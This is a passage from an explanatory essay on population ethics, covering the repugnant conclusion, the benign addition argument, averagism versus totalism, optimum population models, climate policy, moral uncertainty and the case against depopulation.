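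The results only partly support Huemer's diagnosis. In the full sample for this experiment, 96 of the 622 recruits took level 0 to mean extreme unhappiness despite the instructions, so people can misplace the zero. Yet the pattern was the same with or without those recruits, and a life at level 50 is nowhere near zero anyway. Participants did barely respond to the number of happy people, since increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion moved the average rating by less than 0.3. But when another group compared 1,000 people at minus 100 with larger populations at minus 50, the same increase moved ratings by between 0.7 and 1 point towards the option with less total suffering. So people can give some weight to very large numbers when the lives are bad, which suggests that they do not simply fail to imagine the billion happy people. They seem to care less about adding good lives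 than about preventing bad ones, much as Parfit did when he tried to limit the value of quantity but not the badness of suffering.

They may still think adding happy people makes the world better. In a separate experiment, participants judged that adding one very happy person did so, whether the world was empty or already contained 10 billion people at level 0.

There are also reasons not to put much weight on these answers. In one experiment, participants on average preferred a billion happy people to ten billion equally happy ones, and several mentioned overcrowding although the instructions had ruled it out. In another, participants compared 1,000 people at minus 100 with a population of 1,000 such people and 1,000 more at minus 90. On average they favoured the second, which has higher average welfare but almost twice as much suffering. When asked about such additions in the abstract,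 participants called them bad. A focus on averages that leads people to approve of adding 1,000 people in near-maximal agony is not a good guide to Z either. The table above shows that reflection weakened this focus, but not enough to make participants prefer the billion people at level 50.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. In his summary, David Reinstein calls the paper a strong start that needs follow-up work before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people think.

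### The benign addition argument

We may have to give up even a fairly reliable intuition if it conflicts with stronger ones. Huemer's main argument is a version of Parfit's paradox in which the original people benefit when others are added. He starts with a million people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at level 1, and the second puts all 100 million at level 3. Huemer thinks each change is an improvement, so he concludes that the final population is better than the first.

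Huemer's steps are much like those of Arrhenius's second theorem, but he gives a further argument for the first. His Modal Pareto Principle says that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The first step meets this condition because the original people gain a point and the newcomers would rather live at level 1 than not at all. Huemer argues that those who think merely possible people don't count should also accept this step, because the people who exist either way are better off. The remaining critics think that a crowd of mediocre lives makes the world worse without being bad for anyone, so they will reject the principle too.

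The second change raises both total and average wellbeing and removes all inequality. Huemer concludes that only someone who thinks equality is bad could object to it. That seems too quick, because someone can have the familiar doubt about trading enormous losses to a few for tiny benefits to many without disliking equality.

He also needs transitivity, which he defends with a money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, they would pay a little to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, and then to swap B for A, and they could go on paying forever.

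Huemer argues that it is reasonable to revise an intuition if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared ones, if we can explain how people might have come to hold it by mistake, and if several independent arguments count against it. An intuition is also weakened if no good theory explains it while a simple theory explains the opposite view. He thinks all of this is true of the intuition about A and Z. One of his independent arguments concerns a couple who are wondering whether to have a third child. The child would have a good life, but the couple would be slightly worse off overall, and a friend advises that it would be better not to. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later the friend says in front of her that it would have been better if she had never been born. The advice sounded sensible but the remark sounds monstrous, and Huemer takes the contrast as evidence of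 a bias against people who do not yet exist. But the remark might sound monstrous mainly because Sally's parents and their friend now owe her love and respect, which would not show that the advice was wrong.

Tännsjö challenges the intuition differently, arguing that it counts against the repugnant conclusion as such only if it persists whatever kinds of lives we imagine in A and Z. Suppose that A contains 10 billion blue whales, each of which feeds contentedly for eighty years and accumulates 1,000 units of happiness. Z contains people with ordinary human lives. They spend a third of their time asleep, a third troubled by anxiety, grief or unrequited love, and a third quite happy, and each accumulates one unit. Tännsjö doubts that A still seems better than Z in this case.

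He infers that people are really bothered by the loss of the best things in life. Parfit had come close to saying this. He usually imagined the people in Z living on "muzak and potatoes", and later wrote that if Z kept all the best things in life, thinly spread, the belief that Z is better would be "less repugnant", though still hard to accept.

This may be right about the source of the repugnance, but it does not rescue the conclusion. The conclusion is about *every* population of excellent lives, so a single exception would make it false, as Tännsjö acknowledges. If no number of lives of muzak and potatoes is better than 10 billion lives full of friendship and great music, the conclusion is false. Tännsjö suggests that anyone who cares about higher pleasures could give them extra weight. But a finite extra weight would only increase the number of people needed in Z, so the resulting theory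 would still imply the conclusion.

### Versions of the conclusion for other theories

Parfit compares A and Z as if nobody else ever existed. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that we should also ask which group it would be better to add to an existing population whose members the choice does not affect. In the earlier example with 1,000 people at minus 10, averagism favoured adding the drab lives. It can do so even if the existing people are not miserable. If they are at 0, adding ten people at 100 raises the average to 0.990, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to 0.999.

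The same thing happens with larger numbers. If *N* people exist at level 0, adding *n* people at level 100 brings the average to 100*n* ÷ (*N* + *n*), which is below 1 whenever *N* is more than 99 times *n*. If a little over 990 billion neutral lives already exist, adding some huge number of lives at level 1 is therefore better than adding Parfit's 10 billion excellent lives. Under the variable-value view in the earlier example, which has a cap of 10 billion, a little over 980 billion neutral lives are enough.

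The general proof has the same structure. It uses a population's equally distributed equivalent, the level at which a population of the same size, with everyone equally well off, would be equally good. (For averagism, this is the average.) Budolfson and Spears assume that when enough people join a population at some level, its equivalent approaches that level. They choose a background population so large and so badly off that even with the excellent lives added, the equivalent stays below a very low positive level. Adding enough people at that low level instead produces a larger population with a higher equivalent, which the theories in question rank higher.

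Totalism also avoids some cases of this kind that averagism does not. If the 1,000 existing people are at welfare level minus 10, averagism favours adding a million people at level 0 over adding ten at level 100, because the million neutral lives raise the average almost to zero, whereas totalism favours adding the ten.

Budolfson and Spears conclude that no plausible theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion, so avoiding it cannot be a requirement. Their proof is narrower than this claim. A critical-level view with its level at 5 counts every added life at level 1 as a loss, whatever the background, and they concede in a note that the proof covers such views only if we measure wellbeing from the critical level. The proof also does not cover Sider's geometrism or lexical views, which they argue have repugnant implications of their own. A lexical view, for example, can favour giving one well-off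 person another minute of opera even if everyone else must then live in constant intestinal pain instead of enjoying plenty of muzak and potatoes. This implication is a serious objection to lexical views, but it differs from the repugnant conclusion.

Sakamoto replies in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that the version with a background population need not be counterintuitive, and that the impossibility proof depends on assumptions that many acceptable orderings do not satisfy. Whether he is right about the intuition depends on why one objected to Z. Someone who dislikes a world in which nearly everyone's life is drab may not mind the new version, since 990 billion neutral lives in the background make the world drab either way. But if the objection was that no number of drab lives is worth as much as 10 billion excellent ones, it should not matter who else exists.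 People who object for that reason should not be averagists, which is probably the most important thing that Budolfson and Spears establish.

### The meaning of "worth living"

According to the statement, Broome suggests that the repugnant conclusion may be ill-defined. What counts as a life worth living may be unclear outside a particular context. And if "worth living" means that adding the life makes the world better, we need a complete theory of population before we can say which lives are worth living.

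Whether the critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion depends on what we mean by a life worth living. In the earlier example, each person counted for their wellbeing minus 5, so a little over 950 billion people at level 6 were better than A. If zero marks a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, level 6 may be well above barely worth living, and the view avoids the conclusion. But if we call a life worth living only when adding it improves the world, level 5 becomes the new zero. Level 6 is then barely worth living, and the view implies the conclusion even though it ranks every population as before.

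Defenders of the usual definition can reply that we understand well enough what makes a life neutral for the person who lives it. Huemer describes the neutral state as one in which it is a matter of indifference whether one continues or ceases to exist. Perhaps nobody can locate that point precisely, but a life of mild contentment with no suffering is surely above it. Doubts about the definition are a reason to be careful about what counts as Z. They don't help Huemer and Tännsjö, who need the conclusion to be meaningful in order to argue that it is true.

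### Replies to the statement

Spears (2021), one of the signers, announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several commenters objected to it. One complained of "a problematic whiff" of an appeal to authority and social pressure, since the statement contained little argument. Another thought it would not have been fit to publish without so many distinguished names. Another objection was that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might think the repugnant conclusion very important. A third commenter compared the statement unfavourably with the work of philosophers such as W. V. Quine, who attacked a stale debate but also showed what better work would look like.

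Spears answered that the statement takes a substantive position and is not just a call for less attention to the topic. He added that population ethics has always included economists as well as philosophers, and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. He responded to the worry that such papers create bad incentives by saying that academic publishing is never a level playing field. He did not directly answer the point about dissenters, which seems fair, because twenty-nine signatures show that respected people reject the requirement but not how many others accept it. Another commenter suggested that the statement does point to better work, on problems that bear on real decisions, though it offers more of a general direction than a research programme.

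One commenter challenged the second of the agreed claims and argued that the more moral intuitions we have to abandon, the more we should doubt the rest. A conflict between intuitions shows only that at least one of them is false, but it makes it riskier to rely on any of them, including the ones Huemer uses as premises.

Parfit became less sure that a repugnant implication was enough to refute an argument. Zuber and colleagues quote a 2017 article in which he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible. He was conceding a point about method and did not say that Z is better than A. The signers allow that he might never have agreed with their three claims. Two signers, William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, later worked on the Saturation View, which is designed to avoid the repugnant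 conclusion. Their positions are consistent, since one can think that a theory may be adequate without avoiding the conclusion and still prefer a theory that avoids it.

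## What does the repugnant conclusion imply for how many people there should be?

Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion need not want the world's population to grow, and the 2021 statement took no position on population policy. The conclusion ranks imaginable populations of any size. Showing that a larger population would make the real world better also requires facts about how additional people affect everyone else, and showing that anyone has a duty to have children requires a theory of duty as well.

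Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, treats totalism as arguably the leading theory, but she denies that it would be better in practice to increase numbers until lives are barely worth living. Parfit compared A with Z on the assumption that nothing else differs. In reality, the number of people alive affects how much land, food and energy each of them has, and perhaps how long humanity survives. Arguments about overpopulation usually concern the number alive at one time, but a population axiology covers everyone who ever lives. A crowded century could therefore reduce the total number of people in history if it caused humanity to die out sooner.

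A ranking of outcomes also doesn't determine what anyone should do. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, note that totalism leaves open whether people must do as much good as possible, need only do enough, or may pursue the good only within certain limits. A totalist can therefore allow, as Broome does, that a couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless. Respect for rights also limits what governments may do. Budolfson and Spears note that some states have used coercion to change birth rates. They also find that across developing countries, women have, on average, close to the number of children they say they want. A government that wanted to change birth rates quickly would probably have to override people's wishes.

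### A simple model of the best population size

An invented example shows how the theories differ when resources are limited. Suppose people share equally a fixed stock of resources, enough to keep 100 billion of them at subsistence. A person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their consumption to subsistence consumption, so a life at subsistence is neutral and each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7. With *N* billion people, each has a wellbeing of ln(100 ÷ *N*).

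| Theory | Best population | Wellbeing level | Consumption (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | about 37 billion | 1 | 2.7 |
| Critical-level view, level 1 | about 13.5 billion | 2 | 7.4 |
| Variable-value view, cap 10 billion | about 11.6 billion | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Averagism | as few as possible | as high as possible | as high as possible |

Each newcomer takes a share of the resources and so lowers the combined wellbeing of everyone else by about one unit, however many people there are. Totalism therefore favours adding people only while a newcomer's wellbeing is above 1. With a critical level of 1, a newcomer's life counts for its wellbeing minus 1, so that wellbeing has to be above 2 to make up for the loss. Averagism favours a tiny population with a huge amount of resources each.

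Even totalism favors a population well below the maximum. With 90 billion people, each would have a wellbeing level of about 0.1, and their total wellbeing would be only about a quarter of that of 37 billion people. Totalism still implies the repugnant conclusion here, because it ranks 231 billion people at level 0.1, with a total of 23.1 billion, above 10 billion people at level 2.3, with a total of 23 billion. But nobody could bring about the larger population, because the resources support only about 90 billion people at level 0.1.

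The figures deserve little weight. If a life became worth living only at twice subsistence, the best population according to totalism would fall by half, to about 18 billion. Some readers will find a world of 37 billion people living on 2.7 times subsistence too bleak to be the best possible. They may object to totalism, or they may think the model sets too low a level for a life worth living.

### Ideas, the environment and later generations

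The model treats people only as consumers, but they also produce things. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that discussions in population ethics often focus on the downsides of growth and leave out benefits such as the information goods that extra people create. Larger populations also bring economies of scale. Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, imagines a world of ten people, who would be too busy producing food to do any research on solar panels. But the amount of land is fixed. Greaves thinks it is unclear, even approximately, what population size would maximise average wellbeing.

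Some estimates of the best population size are far below today's population. *An optimum world population* puts it at one to two billion, because median consumption would have to rise enormously for everyone to have the option of an adequate standard of living. A totalist would object that this leaves out the value of the lives that would not exist. Greaves raises the same objection to several popular arguments for a smaller population. According to one, the world is overpopulated because people eat an average of 29 grams of animal protein a day, when 40 is probably optimal. That might persuade an averagist, but a totalist can accept a slightly worse diet for the sake of more people.

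The argument from ideas is also weaker than it seems. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that a larger population brings both ideas and people sooner. Suppose finding a cure for a disease takes 20 billion lifetimes of work. Doubling the population brings the cure forward by many years, but 20 billion people still live before anyone finds it. People might therefore live equally good lives, only at earlier dates.

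Greaves makes a similar point about climate change. Peak warming depends almost entirely on cumulative carbon emissions, so halving the population would not reduce it if humanity then took twice as long to emit the same amount. She still thinks, tentatively, that a smaller population would help. The natural flows that limit solar and wind power don't depend on population size, so a smaller population could get more of its energy from them. Slower warming would also leave more time to adapt. Rodents, for example, can move their range by about 12 kilometres per decade, while the climate they depend on may move by 10 to 20 kilometres.

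### Do rival theories agree about climate policy?

Broome has argued that we cannot work out how to respond to climate change without knowing how to value changes in population. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2021), Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears reply that rival theories may recommend the same policy. Climate change could lower both average wellbeing and the number of people who ever live, which gives both averagists and totalists a reason to cut emissions. Suppose that averagism favours an 80 per cent cut by a certain date and totalism a 100 per cent cut, but that at most 60 per cent is politically possible. Both theories then recommend 60 per cent. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best option lies at the edge of what is feasible.

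*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, by Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, supports this only in part. They calculated which path of emissions cuts would maximise total happiness and which would maximise average happiness, and found that the role of population growth in climate policy "depends importantly" on which goal society has. But Budolfson and Spears report that either goal requires faster cuts than the world is making, and very likely faster cuts than are politically feasible. On these figures, averagists and totalists can agree that emissions should be cut faster now, even though they disagree about the ideal policy.

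Arrhenius and colleagues describe cases where such agreement may not be enough. A politician with limited influence may have to trade progress on climate against progress on health care. She needs to know how much worse a 95 per cent cut in emissions would be than a full one, and totalists and averagists can give different answers. They may also disagree about other animals. If a species' average wellbeing stays much the same while its numbers rise and fall, a policy that affects those numbers could matter a great deal to a totalist but hardly at all to an averagist.

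Arrhenius and colleagues also suggest that principles for policy need only hold up to some enormous population size, such as 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. A ranking could follow totalism up to that size and take no position beyond it. It would then not imply the repugnant conclusion in its general form. This is little help to people who dislike the original comparison, because the ranking still puts Z above A in the earlier example, where both populations are far below the limit.

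In *Valuing statistical absences?*, Stawasz and Bressler (2025) argue that governments cannot avoid population ethics when they use benefit-cost analysis to compare policies. A policy that prevents early deaths also affects who is born, because some of the survivors will have children. Analysts usually leave those children out, but Stawasz and Bressler argue that this is not neutral and can be as contestable as valuing their lives. They think the case for including such lives is strongest when a policy affects the risk of mass death or human extinction, and weakest when including them would impede reproductive rights. They suggest that agencies consider doing the analysis both with and without these lives where credible projections exist.

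This advice is compatible with what Arrhenius and colleagues claim, because an agency that did the analysis both ways would discover whether the theories agree, which it cannot assume in advance. Their example is investment in the education of young women in poorer countries, which may lead the women to have fewer children. Totalism and averagism both support it if the reduction in climate change allows more good lives in later centuries than the lower birth rate prevents in this one. Arrhenius and colleagues assume this for the sake of the example, and if it were false, a totalist might have to oppose the policy.

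Budolfson and Spears argue that the theories may agree even about policies meant to change the birth rate, where disagreement might seem most likely, because averagism counts people in the past. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived at an average level of 10, and that 100 billion more will live at level 50, for an overall average of 30. If there were 300 billion future people at level 45 instead, the overall average would be about 36. Averagism therefore favours the larger future, even though future people would be worse off in it. This argument depends on the forecast that future people will live better than past people did. It shows only that both theories can prefer some larger population to the expected one, and they may still disagree about which population would be best.

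### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Greaves and Ord ask how to act when one is unsure which population axiology is correct. They examine the proposal to choose the option with the highest expected moral value, which is the sum of the option's values on each theory, weighted by one's confidence in that theory.

In a choice between 4 people at level 50 and 16 people at level 25, averagism ranks the smaller group higher by 25 points, and totalism ranks the larger group higher by 200. Weighing these differences by confidence, someone who is 90 per cent confident in averagism and 10 per cent confident in totalism gets 22.5 points in favour of the smaller group and 20 in favour of the larger. If both groups are twice the size, the difference in averages is still 25, but the difference in totals is 400, so the larger group ranks higher by 40 points to 22.5. Even with only 1 per cent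 confidence in totalism, the larger group would rank higher if both groups were 13 times their original size.

Greaves and Ord show that the stakes under totalism eventually dwarf those under averagism, variable-value views and the person-affecting views they consider. This holds for adding a person with a below-average life to a large enough population, reducing the risk of extinction, and settling other planets. Critical-level views are the exception, because their stakes also grow without limit. Someone with 40 per cent confidence in totalism and 10 per cent in a critical level of 5 should act as if the critical level were 1.

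They also estimate whether real populations are large enough for this to happen. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, and people alive today could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing. The expected gain is then a tenth of one generation's wellbeing, and the cost is a thousandth. On totalism, the net benefit is 99 times the cost that a person-affecting view would count. One should therefore make the sacrifice if one's confidence in totalism is more than about 1 per cent of one's confidence in the person-affecting view.

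This estimate requires a common scale for the two theories. Greaves and Ord assume that a unit of wellbeing for someone alive today has the same value on both, which seems natural when the theories differ only in whose wellbeing they count. It is much less clear how a point of average wellbeing compares with a point of total wellbeing. If we multiplied all of averagism's values by a million, the smaller group in the earlier example would again rank higher, and the groups would have to be vastly larger before totalism prevailed. Other methods set the scale so that the theories have equal influence, and Greaves and Ord concede that totalism prevails much less easily on these methods.

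Another objection is that the method is fanatical, because it lets a theory one thinks almost certainly false decide what to do if enough is at stake. Someone nearly sure that A is better than Z would have to act as if a large enough population of people just above that person's effective critical level were better than A. Greaves and Ord liken this to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and, however little you believe him, can promise a reward large enough to make handing it over seem worthwhile.

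They reply that reducing extinction risk is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if a claim is unlikely, and that nobody should have less than about 1 per cent confidence in totalism or a critical-level view. This is a reasonable defence of the extinction estimate, but they admit that it does not help with Z. They also allow that one could reasonably reject the whole method because of these results. They set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, so the method does not help anyone who thinks, as Parfit came to, that such comparisons are often imprecise.

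### Fewer people now for a longer future

If the long future matters as much as totalism implies, even a totalist may have reason to want fewer people now. In her 2016 lecture, Greaves argues for this from the plausible assumption that most extinction risk comes from new technology and that good institutions reduce it. Science probably advances roughly in proportion to the number of people, since more people can do more research each year. Institutions take time to improve however many people there are. A larger population would therefore develop dangerous technologies sooner, when its institutions were less ready for them. Greaves gives the example of AI, where it matters whether the mechanisms for making it safe are developed first.

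On totalism, a small reduction in extinction risk would make up for having fewer people in the next century. If 7 billion people are born each century for a million years, 70 trillion people are still to come. A fall in extinction risk of about 1 in 14,000 would then make up for having 5 billion fewer people in the next century, if future lives are about as good as present ones. But if a larger population made extinction less likely, then by the same arithmetic, it would be better to have more people now.

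Which of these is true is an empirical question, and Greaves does not think her argument settles it. Changes in population also affect how rich people are. She notes that a richer society is better able to develop dangerous technology, while a poorer one may go to war over scarce resources. *Population as a global priority?* (Greaves 2017) concludes that there are more direct and effective ways to speed up social progress relative to technology.

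### The case against depopulation

The UN expects the world's population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). An analysis in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, suggests that the peak could come as early as 2053, at 8.9 billion.

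The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the decline after the peak could be fast and that we should want to avoid it. At 1.6 children per woman, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before, and 10 billion people would become about 2.6 billion in five generations. Spears and Geruso think that a shrinking world would have fewer new ideas and fewer people to share fixed costs, and that it is also a loss when good lives are never lived. They want the population to stabilise, not to grow forever, and they reject coercion. They think depopulation would come too late to solve climate change. Budolfson and Spears calculate that even if birth rates everywhere had moved to replacement level at once, there would still be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower.

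Crooked Timber's *What if there were far fewer people?* (2024) gives three reasons to doubt that population decline would matter: people who freely decide not to have children are minding their own business, nobody is wronged by never being born, and fewer people would leave more room for wildlife. The first two are good reasons to deny that anyone has a duty to have children, but a shrinking population could still be a worse outcome. The third is relevant to which outcome is better, and its strength depends on how much other species matter.

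Spears and Geruso's case combines a forecast that birth rates will stay low, an economic claim about ideas and costs, and the ethical claim that good lives add value. An averagist might accept the forecast but object to depopulation only if it made lives worse, and Kuruc's argument makes it less certain that it would. A totalist would also count the lives that depopulation prevented, but should care less about how far the population falls than about whether it ever stops falling. If each generation were three quarters the size of the last, a generation of 10 billion would be followed by only about 30 billion more people. A population that stabilised at 2.6 billion would produce that many in about twelve generations and could then continue for thousands more. A totalist could accept Greaves's argument for a smaller population this century and still agree with Spears and Geruso that the decline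 must eventually stop.
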